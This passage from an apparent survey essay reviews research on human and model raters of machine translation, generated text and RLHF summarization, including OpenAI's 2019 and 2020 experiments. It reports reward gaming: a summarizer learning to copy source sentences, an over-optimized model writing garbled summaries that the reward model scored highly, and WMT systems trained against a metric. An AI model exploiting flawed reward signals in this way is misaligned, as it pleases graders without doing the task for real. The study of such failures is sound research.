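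The two middle columns make a better comparison, because both groups saw the source and used the same scale. The professionals rated Human B a quarter of a point above the best machine system, while the crowd rated them the same. The crowd rated each segment only once and the professionals three times, but with 2,000 segments per system, random noise is unlikely to hide a gap that size. Most of the workers seem to have missed the same things, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct a bias that the raters share.

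Crowd workers did better on English to German. Like the professionals, they ranked the two ordinary human translations first and second, but they scored the better one only 0.20 points above the best machine translation, compared with 1.21 points among professionals.

Linguists produced a third German translation by rewording an existing one as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine, the crowd ranked it fifth, and WMT's own evaluation ranked it last of ten. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. But WMT's raters for English to German were researchers and translators, so the bias isn't confined to crowds.

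The errors that raters marked help explain why a quick reading misleads. In the German translations, about a third of the errors concerned fluency, but raters called only 1.8% of those major. Accuracy errors made up 42% of the total, and 24% of them were major. Ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gives almost the same order as the full score. Raters could therefore find most of the serious mistakes only by comparing the translation with its source.

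Human translators working into English left things out and added things more often than machines did, perhaps to make the text read better. Overall, though, machine translations received 1.5 times as many penalty points as human ones in English and 2.9 times as many in German.

Automatic metrics, which typically score a translation by its similarity to a human one, agreed with the experts more on average than WMT's human raters did when only machine systems were compared. WMT's raters put 67% of the German pairs of systems and 64% of the English pairs in the same order as the experts' MQM scores. The metrics averaged about 82% and 72%, where chance would give 50%. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the ranking, the metrics fell to about 56% and 58%. The metrics were useful for comparing machine systems, but they failed to rank the human translations above them as the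 experts had.

MQM's use as the standard here is open to question because the six translators weren't equally strict. Their average scores varied by up to 20% around the mean for German and 30% for English. But the other group of professionals, who used only the simple scale, produced nearly the same ranking. So the translators' skill seems to account for most of the change in order, while MQM made the gaps between people and machines larger and easier to measure.

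### Crowd workers and GPT-3

A rater can at least check a translation against its source text, but a story or news article written by a language model has no original to compare it with. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested what crowd workers notice in such text.

In one study, 780 workers in the United States with good approval records each labeled five passages, a little over 100 words long, as human or machine-written. The passages were stories, local news and recipes. Half the workers saw human text mixed with output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the other half saw it mixed with output from GPT-3, its much larger successor. The first group was right 57.9% of the time and the second 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. Yet workers in the second group chose "definitely" over "possibly" for about half of their answers.

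Clark and colleagues then sorted the reasons in 150 of the comments about GPT-3. About 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker decided that a person had written a GPT-3 story because it was about a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son, a wish the worker thought a machine wouldn't understand. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. For example, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer, while others took them as a sign of a machine.

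A few minutes of training changed what another 1,170 workers paid attention to, but didn't make them much better at the task. Written advice to look for repetition and factual errors raised accuracy to 52%, practice on pairs of human and machine texts raised it to 53%, and three practice passages with the answers explained raised it to 55%. Only the increase to 55% was significant, and only when the three kinds of text were combined. After the practice passages, the share of workers' reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%, and the share that concerned form fell to about 33%.

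Telling human from machine text is a different task from judging quality. The human stories came from Reddit, with no filter for quality, and GPT-3's may have been just as good. If so, workers who couldn't tell them apart made no mistake about quality. The passages were also short, which left less room for a story to contradict itself. The 49.9% result is therefore weak evidence of whether crowd workers can recognize good writing. The reasons workers gave are more informative, because someone who judges authorship by spelling and tone may well judge quality the same way.

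In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowd workers and English teachers rate stories for qualities such as grammar and coherence. The teachers' ratings separated human-written stories from model-generated ones, but the crowd workers' ratings did not, even though the workers had passed strict entry requirements. The workers did better when they saw a human-written story and a generated one together, which let them calibrate their scores.

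The objection has less force against the translation studies. The translators in Läubli's and Freitag's studies judged quality without knowing which versions were human, and Freitag's also had to mark the words that were wrong. Professionals may object to awkward phrasing that ordinary readers don't mind, but a reader who is told that the clinic opened in March has been misinformed, whether or not they notice.

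### How WMT collects judgments now

WMT has since adopted much of what these critics recommended. In its 2024 campaign, some raters marked errors using MQM, and others used a cheaper method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). In ESA, the rater highlights each error, labels it major or minor without naming its type, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make raters take them into account in the score. WMT (2025) offered researchers 130,000 of these judgments as development data.

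*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the following year's procedure. Raters judged passages of whole documents, and for transcribed speech they could watch the original video. Each passage received two ratings. All raters on a language pair also rated one shared set of passages, which let the organizers estimate how strict and how reliable each rater was.

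Many of the raters were professional translators or linguists, but WMT still used crowdsourcing for six language pairs, including English to Ukrainian and English to Maasai. These raters, whom WMT calls a "paid expert crowd", were bilingual native speakers with a strong record on the Toloka platform. Agreement between raters ranged from a correlation of 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement.

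Under this stricter procedure, the human translations reached the top group in only six of fifteen language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine did significantly better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in fourteen pairs. Microsoft's 2018 claim was therefore premature, but machines have since reached parity for many languages in a much harder test.

Human raters also corrected the automatic metrics. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues note that some competitors had used one of the metrics as a reward model, so their systems' high scores on it partly reflected training for that metric.

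WMT (2026) announced that for 2026 people would judge every system except obviously broken ones, and that it would no longer publish a preliminary ranking based on metrics. It also planned a "contrastive" form of ESA, in which raters mark errors while comparing different translations of the same text. Many language pairs would have no human reference translation.

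## OpenAI's summarization experiments of 2019 and 2020

The raters in the translation studies only ranked finished systems. In 2019 OpenAI used raters' choices to train the summarizer that learned mainly to copy. A year later, several of the same researchers trained and supervised the raters themselves and got much better results. The two studies are close to a before-and-after test of careful labelling, although other things also changed between them.

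### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They bought comparisons from Scale AI, a company that supplies freelance raters. For each prompt a rater saw four outputs and picked the best, because reading the prompt takes time and four options make better use of it than two. The reward model gave each output a score *r*, and the researchers fitted it so that

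P(rater picks b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

With two outputs instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry model. An output that scores one point higher than three others with equal scores should win about 48% of the time, compared with 25% if the choice were random.

In two simple tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book for about 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), either in a happy tone or with vivid physical detail. A rater can tell whether a sentence is cheerful just by reading it. Raters preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's text 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons hardly improved the results.

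Summaries were harder. Raters had to read a text of up to 500 tokens before they could judge, and the main models used 60,000 comparisons each. One set of texts came from the news sites of CNN and the Daily Mail. The other, called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), consisted of Reddit posts that their authors had summed up in a line or two. To test the results, Ziegler and colleagues had three raters compare summaries of 1,024 texts from each set and took the majority's choice:

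| How often raters chose the first of the two | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, against the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Trained model, against the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| The text's first three sentences, against the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |

Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The model had learned to do something similar, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on news articles. It copied selectively, using the opening words of 28% of Reddit posts but almost never when a post began with "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so training with the reward model may have added only the copying.

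### Why raters favoured copied sentences

Copying the source text is the easiest way for a summary to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each set themselves. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the TL;DR summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A version of GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries did so in 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The instructions told raters to mark down any summary containing information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and those summaries were usually accurate. If raters chose them, training reinforced the copying. On this reading, the raters were correctly following incomplete instructions.

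This doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to human summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers themselves found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspected that raters were saving time. A rater can easily recognize a sentence copied from the text, and choosing it will rarely mean choosing a false summary. Judging whether it conveys the point of the whole post takes longer. If the researchers were right, raters relied on copying as a surface feature that happened to go with accuracy.

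The agreement rates fit this suspicion. Ziegler and colleagues took 100 items from each of two tasks after the fact, had two of the researchers label each one, and compared their choices with the raters':

| How often two people chose the same output of four | Happy continuations | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
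| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters on TL;DR, but the detailed table gives 46% for pairs of raters and 38% for researchers and raters. The figures in the main text seem to come from the wrong row of the table.

If raters were merely careless, a rater should agree with a careful researcher more often than with another careless rater. This happened with the happy continuations. With the summaries, raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if the raters shared a habit that the researchers lacked. The evidence is weak because the 38% has a margin of error of five points either way. The 100 items also came from the original GPT-2, so they don't show how raters behaved later, when most of what they saw was copied.

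### Labels in half an hour

Scale did check the raters' work. It first had a small group of trusted raters label a set of benchmark items, and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers also supplied written instructions and about 100 worked examples. The checks might have worked if the labels had not been needed so fast.

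The hurry came from a decision to collect labels while the model was training. A reward model is reliable only for the kinds of output it has seen, and a language model in training begins to write things that no rater has judged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept sending the newest outputs to raters and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. Raters preferred the resulting summaries about 65% of the time to those of a model trained only with ratings of the original GPT-2's output. The second model often got facts wrong.

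OpenAI reports that the labels had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to inspect them. By the time Scale identified a bad freelancer, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's choices. The benchmark items used to test freelancers also became less useful during training. They were outputs of the original GPT-2, and at first they looked just like the real work. Once the trained model began copying whole sentences, a freelancer could tell the two apart, and could pass the tests while taking a shortcut on everything else. Nobody has shown that any freelancer did this deliberately. The researchers often noticed a fall in quality only after a training run had ended.

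Collecting more labels didn't reliably help either. On TL;DR, raters preferred the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but preferred it to the one trained on 30,000 in only 40%. With 1,024 texts, the random error in such a percentage is about 1.6 points, so 40% is too far below half to be explained by the choice of texts. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the result to noise elsewhere in the process. Training the same model twice can give quite different results, and they couldn't afford to repeat each run with new human labels. They concluded that data quality, which live collection made worse, was the main limit on their experiments, and they planned to collect the next labels in batches.

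### Trained raters, working in batches

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, carried out that plan on the TL;DR posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, each between two summaries. The earlier raters had made 60,000 choices for each set of texts, but they were picking the best of four outputs. Each choice therefore gave three pairwise results, for a total of 180,000 per set.

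The researchers first compared many summaries themselves so that they could explain what they wanted. They decided that a good summary should convey the post faithfully to someone who will never read it. They then hired about 80 contractors and, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. Contractors no longer earned more by hurrying, although they still had to meet a minimum speed.

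New raters labelled a shared set of items in a paid training round. After labelling some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. In the main task, raters first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Then they read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

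Working in batches gave the researchers time to look at the results. Each rater labelled some items that others also labelled, and the researchers used the disagreements to give feedback. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls with individual raters, regularly compared the raters' choices with their own, and let the weakest raters go.

On a subset of the comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The subset consisted of pairs written by one particular model, for which the researchers had labelled the most items themselves. Over the whole training set the estimate for raters and researchers was about 73%. These figures can't be set directly beside the 38% of 2019, because the chance level is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Correcting for that gives a fairer comparison:

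| Share of the way from chance to perfect agreement, TL;DR | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a rater | 17% | 46% (54% on the subset) |
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |

The researchers agreed with one another about as often in both years, which suggests that the task had not simply become easier. The raters had moved most of the way towards the researchers' view, and on this measure matched it. Even using the 46% from the earlier paper's main text, the raters' figure for 2019 would be only 28%. The correction is rough because picking the best of four is a different task from choosing between two, and because the 2020 calculation left out items on which someone had no preference.

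The models improved as well. Raters preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. A model about ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries managed 43%, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons reached about 70%. These percentages are lower than the 96% from 2019 but more meaningful, because the raters now shared the researchers' idea of a good summary. In a separate test, raters gave the largest model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, though they still found factual errors in some of its summaries.

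Even with careful labels, the reward model was reliable only up to a point. When the researchers relaxed the penalty for drifting from the starting point, the model produced summaries that scored highly but were useless. In OpenAI's example, a 28-year-old wonders in a post whether it's too late to take up gymnastics, and the most heavily trained model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The best summaries had a predicted score about equal to that of the top 1% of human-written ones. Beyond that point, people's ratings fell as the reward model's scores rose.

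### How much the labels explain

It would be easy to conclude that better labels turned a copying machine into a good summarizer. But the researchers changed several other things at the same time:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point for the main models | GPT-2 as it was | A model already trained on human-written summaries |
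| Reddit posts | Unfiltered by topic | Only topics a general reader can follow |
| Longest summary allowed | 75 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Choice offered to raters | Best of four | Better of two |

The starting point matters most for copying, and the 2019 experiments provide evidence of this. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version that began from a model trained on human-written summaries and then learned from the comparisons. It had the same kind of raters, the same instructions and the same live collection as their main model, yet it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on the news. The researchers could therefore have removed most of the copying without improving the labels. They would still not have had a good summarizer, because the version that copied less was accurate on only 11 of 30 Reddit posts, and raters chose the copying model over it 80% of the time.

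Model size also affects the quality of summaries. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 experiment in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Quality rose with size, and the two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. All three sizes learned from the same data, so better labels can't explain those gains. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries instead of people, so the exact win rates are less reliable than the upward trend, which matches what OpenAI found with its own raters.

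Gwern, a blogger, had tried the 2019 method on music and found the results frustrating. The labels can hardly have been to blame, since Gwern rated the samples personally and nobody could have judged Gwern's taste better. In the discussion under nostalgebraist's *on learning to summarize*, Gwern blames the reward model, saying it was too small to learn subtle preferences from so few examples. Another commenter there guesses that OpenAI's results improved mainly because of better labels and a larger model together. This seems the most reasonable reading of the two papers, which don't show how much each change contributed.

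In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer asked whether the researchers had tested their belief that collecting labels in batches works better than collecting them live. Another wanted the earlier model included as a baseline and doubted that keeping in close touch with raters counted as a contribution, but later raised the paper's score from 2 to 6. Neither study ran a clean test, which would train the same model from the same starting point on both kinds of labels and have independent experts judge the results. Even that test would not show which part of the new procedure mattered, because the 2020 study introduced batches, hourly pay, rater training and feedback together.

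As nostalgebraist points out, the final scores apparently came from the same raters whose choices had trained the model. A model trained to suit someone's taste will please that person more than one that wasn't, even if the taste is bad. This objection applies fully to the 96% figure from 2019 but is weaker for 2020, because the researchers also labelled some of the final comparisons and agreed with the raters 73% of the time, as often as the raters agreed with one another.

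The strongest evidence for the effect of the new labelling comes from summaries made by copying sentences from the post. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's summary 97% of the time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues report, simple copying of this kind did poorly on TL;DR. No language model wrote these summaries, so a model's size and starting point can't explain the change. The tighter length limit may have contributed, since three sentences often don't fit into 48 tokens, and so may the selection of posts. But such a large change on the same kind of text is hard to explain unless the raters had begun to judge differently.

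### When trained raters still chose the copy

The 2020 raters also compared summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and they still preferred the articles' first three sentences to the human-written summaries. On a seven-point scale, they gave the copied openings an average of 6.23 and the human summaries 5.54. This suggests that hurried raters are not the only ones who favour copied text.

Stiennon and colleagues suspected a mistake and checked a sample of the judgments by hand. In 20 of 143 cases, a rater had scored the copied opening at least three points above the human summary. The researchers read the raters' explanations and generally agreed with them. Thirteen of the 20 human summaries left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that the article didn't. This is probably because the summaries are the "highlights" that news sites print beside a story, written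 for someone who has already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves the headlines out. A rater who had only the article would think that the writer had made things up.

Some of the raters' choices that looked lazy in 2019 may therefore have been sensible. The first three sentences of a news story are usually a decent summary, because reporters put the main facts at the top, and the raters were instructed to penalize unsupported claims. The finding from the 20 cases seems to conflict with the researchers' earlier statement that the human summaries were accurate, but those cases were the most lopsided, so both could be true of the dataset as a whole. Even so, the 2019 raters deserve more credit for their judgments of news summaries than they got at the time. Their judgments on Reddit posts, which seldom open with the main point, are much harder to defend.

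Length also explains part of the preference. The copied openings averaged 475 characters and the human summaries 314. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that openings cut to the same length as the human summaries would have scored 5.68, which would remove about four fifths of their lead.

The trained raters, too, preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. To measure the effect of length, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted each choice from the model and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. At equal lengths, the largest model's estimated win rate over the human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%. Some of the raters' preference for length was reasonable, but the reward model favored length more than they did. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, raters preferred the improved version 76% of the time,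 while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Using the majority label from three raters instead of one rater's label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually bought one label per item, because the same money then covered three times as many summaries. Excluding the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

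## What raters miss when answers are long, confident or well presented

The raters in OpenAI's summarization experiments could check each summary against the original text, but most chatbot answers come without a source to check. Since 2023 several research groups have studied which errors raters catch in such answers. Some altered an answer's tone or length, or planted errors in it, and measured how the ratings changed. Others looked for patterns in choices people had already made, which is weaker evidence.

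### What one overall score reflects

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowd workers to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, including refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, false statements and "inconsistency" (misreporting information from the prompt).

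The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the first group's scores from the second group's error reports. Refusing to answer lowered a text's score the most. False statements and inconsistency lowered it by much less. Harmful content and bad grammar had no weight, probably because fewer than 1% of the texts had these faults.

Nobody varied the errors in this experiment, so the low weight for false statements may mean that the scorers didn't notice or mind them, or that the error checkers reported them too unreliably for a link with the scores to show. The second is probably part of the reason. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes slipped in an answer to a different prompt. Workers rated it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these misplaced answers,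 although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence how they answered the specific questions.

Raters give accuracy more weight when they are trained and have the source in front of them. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) took 5,000 human choices between pairs of Reddit summaries, from data OpenAI released in 2020, and listed each summary's properties. They measured length by counting words and characters, and used GPT-4 to judge properties such as clarity and the number of invented facts. They then ranked the properties with the Bradley–Terry model. Each time a rater preferred one summary, they counted every property found only in that summary as beating every property found only in the other.

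Serving the same purpose as the original post (asking for advice, for example) ranked first, followed by clarity, a matching style and fluency. Having no invented facts ranked only seventh, just ahead of being very long. Accuracy still mattered, since having many invented facts ranked last. The published strengths imply that a summary with no invented facts beats one with many 85% of the time, while a summary in the longest quarter beats one in the shortest quarter 71% of the time.

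These findings are only correlations, and the properties overlap. Short summaries also leave more out, and fluent ones tend to be accurate, so the method credits some properties with the influence of others. GPT-4 also made labelling errors, and in a manual check it was right about invented facts 89% of the time. In the news summaries that Hu and colleagues also examined, raters more clearly preferred longer summaries, perhaps because these give more of the story.

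### A confident tone

For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers. They gave the language models a hidden instruction to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowd workers checked the results for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported factual errors in these shares of the answers:

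| | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious answers | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive answers | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors. The same was true of inconsistency, which the workers found in 2.6% of the assertive answers and the researchers found in 19.3%.

The instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. In its cautious mode, one model answered a request for a sloe gin recipe with a disclaimer that it didn't know much about sloe gin, followed by instructions for making ordinary gin. Cautious answers were also shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, which helps explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them but not why the workers found more. The researchers' figures are rough, since 300 answers spread over five versions leaves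 at most about 60 for each, and the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also had a stake in the results. Even so, the crowd missed most of the errors at every setting except the cautious one.

The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent under three minutes reading two answers and answering seven questions about each, though professional fact-checkers can need that long to check a single claim.

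Overall scores rose slightly with assertiveness, and the cautious answers scored worst. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but it's unclear which influenced the other, because good answers may also sound more certain. Technical language, which the researchers varied in the same way, misled workers less. Workers reported about as many factual errors in answers written in simple words (5.1%) as in those full of long words and jargon (4.4%), and the researchers found fewer errors in the answers with jargon.

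### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Training a weak model to write like a strong one also changes its style without improving its knowledge much. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

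Training a 13-billion-parameter model to imitate ChatGPT taught it little that benchmarks could detect, but greatly changed its style. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the model did the same 13% of the time before the training, and the most heavily trained version did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

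In one example, someone asks ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both answers open with a short overview, list the differences and end with a summary. Few people outside the field could tell that ChatGPT's answer is mostly right and the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

Gudibande and colleagues varied the training data and inferred that style explains the high ratings. The imitations deserved some of the praise, because they stayed on task while the untrained models often ignored the request. The workers also noticed ability, since their ratings rose with the size of the underlying model. The prompts they judged differed from the benchmark's questions, so the imitations may have been closer to ChatGPT on everyday requests than on trivia. Settling this would have required fact-checking the 255 pairs of answers.

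### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji planted flaws in answers, so they knew which ones were wrong, and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Asking for separate judgments on several qualities, including accuracy, improved the language models' evaluations but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'.

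This ranking is partly defensible, because a full answer with a small mistake may be more useful than a short one. It's harder to defend accepting a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning just above it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 logic problems, each with GPT-5's step-by-step analysis and conclusion, and asked whether each response was correct. For seven of the problems, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning. The participants earned \$70 an hour, and their only job was to spot errors, which required no outside information.

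Raters caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They also rejected some correct responses. They accepted about 75% of the wrong short responses and 71% of the right ones, so their verdicts on short responses did not help distinguish right from wrong.

The effect of length is much less certain than the overall failure. Friedman and colleagues sorted the 15 responses by word count, from 42 to 150, instead of writing each one at three lengths. This left only two or three altered responses in a typical group. The medium group may have had the errors that were easiest to spot, and the margins of error overlap.

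### Rewriting the same answer

A cleaner way to test the effect of length or format is to rewrite a single answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, turn them into lists, or add jargon, flattery or vague claims. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature. People compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

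On average, raters slightly disliked the five features, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and being preferred. They chose the flattering version only about half the time. Lists were popular, however. Reward models strongly favoured them, and the human majority disagreed with the models on only about 15% of those pairs.

The rewrites still changed the content a little. In one sample pair, the short version says that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress, and the long one adds jogging, thirty minutes a day and a stress hormone. More importantly, the rewrites padded answers on purpose, and people can recognize padding. Results from these rewrites don't show whether raters would notice one wrong date in an experienced writer's long answer. In ordinary training data, where content wasn't held fixed, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters chose the answer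 with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. Some of that preference may have been for other things the list-writing model did well.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared passages of scientific writing with a language model's paraphrases of them. They tended to find the paraphrases clearer and more exciting, but they disagreed about which version to trust. Some clearly trusted the human originals more, while others strongly favoured the paraphrases. Both versions described the same research, so the difference in trust came from the wording.

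In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote advice from Reddit. The rewrites it produced on its own averaged 317 words, up from 113, and ranked best overall. Rewrites guided by an expert stayed near 120 words and ranked last. But the rewriting also changed the advice itself, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to length.

Even the wait for an answer can affect how people judge it. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) varied how long people waited for a chatbot's reply. Participants considered answers more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2, though the effect was small and the wait made no difference to how clear they found the answers.

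### Citations, where more is not always better

If raters simply rewarded whatever looked thorough, they should prefer answers with many citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tested this on 12,249 choices that 102 researchers had made between AI answers to scientific questions. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with its being chosen when the other measured features were equal. One feature was citation diversity, which is zero for an answer that cites one paper eight times and higher for an answer that spreads eight citations evenly over four papers.

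An answer one standard deviation ahead in diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one a standard deviation ahead in total citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. Length had no clear effect. In a smaller set of 169 choices by 31 annotators with PhD-level training, the gain for diversity was 11.7 points and the loss for total citations was 6.5 points, but longer answers also gained 21.4 points.

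With diversity held equal, extra citations are largely repeated references to the same papers, so the raters may have disliked clutter rather than thorough sourcing. They were also researchers who could open the cited papers, and crowd workers might behave differently. These are correlations, as Hou and colleagues stress, but they're enough to rule out a universal rule that raters prefer more of everything. In the smaller set, raters also marked answers down by about 10 points when the citation numbers didn't match the reference list. That is sensible, although a rater can spot the mismatch without reading the sources.

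### Good charts against correct analysis

Users of DSArena, a voting site for data analysis, have more reason to care about accuracy than hired raters do, because they upload their own data and questions. Two AI systems each produce a full report, and the user picks one without knowing which system wrote it. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. The most common reason users gave for their choice was that the report was more complete (61% of the votes with a stated reason), ahead of greater accuracy (48%).

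Reports won more often if they had more figures and tables or took longer to produce, even after the researchers controlled for which models were competing and for the other features they measured. Word count made no clear difference after they controlled for figures, tables and running time. The researchers did not vary these features experimentally, and a system that runs longer may really do more checks.

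Raters' choices are most revealing when the better-presented answer is not the more correct one. Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the same pairs. In 37 of them, the models agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 pairs (40.5%), while the three models chose it in 29, 25 and 29.

In one case the task was a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event happens. The user picked the report with the stronger charts. All three models picked the other report, and two of them explained that it dealt properly with subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended and did not treat "no significant difference" as proof that two groups were the same.

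Fifteen out of 37 is close enough to half that it could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that users prefer the less correct report. But correctness gave a report no visible advantage when its charts were worse. This finding relies on the models' ratings of correctness, because no statistician checked the reports independently. It's also unsurprising that the models usually voted for the report they had rated more correct.

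### Whether model judges avoid the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models as cheap substitutes for human raters, so it matters whether the models share people's weaknesses. In the 500 DSArena pairs, users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the models. The sample may not be typical, though, because across all 2,038 votes the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time.

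The models chose the report with more tool calls (steps in which the system runs code or opens a file) 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for users. Making many tool calls doesn't guarantee a sound analysis either.

Models did worse than people at judging rewritten answers. The three models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges picked the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people, and were also much more likely than people to pick vague answers. When reward models are included, models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. GPT-4 judged the imitation models' answers much as the crowd workers did, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. *Style Outweighs Substance*, which is separate from Wu and Aji's paper, compared model judges' preferences with direct measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction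 following, and found no correlation.

Hou and colleagues tested whether model judges detect bad references by corrupting each answer's reference list and leaving its text unchanged. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the four judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. But wrong years in the past lowered it more than years in the future, even though future years are plainly impossible, and attaching the links to the wrong papers lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they couldn't check whether a paper supported the claim beside it.

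How often a model agrees with people doesn't show which is right when they disagree. In Hu and colleagues' data, GPT-4 picked the same Reddit summary as OpenAI's trained raters 73% of the time. Agreement was 81% when the rater was sure and 61% when the rater saw only a possible difference. On DSArena, each model agreed with users on about two thirds of pairs, but the remaining disagreements were enough to reorder the leaderboard. The rankings from the models' votes correlated at only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking from users' votes on the same 500 pairs.

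## What models learn when trained on these choices

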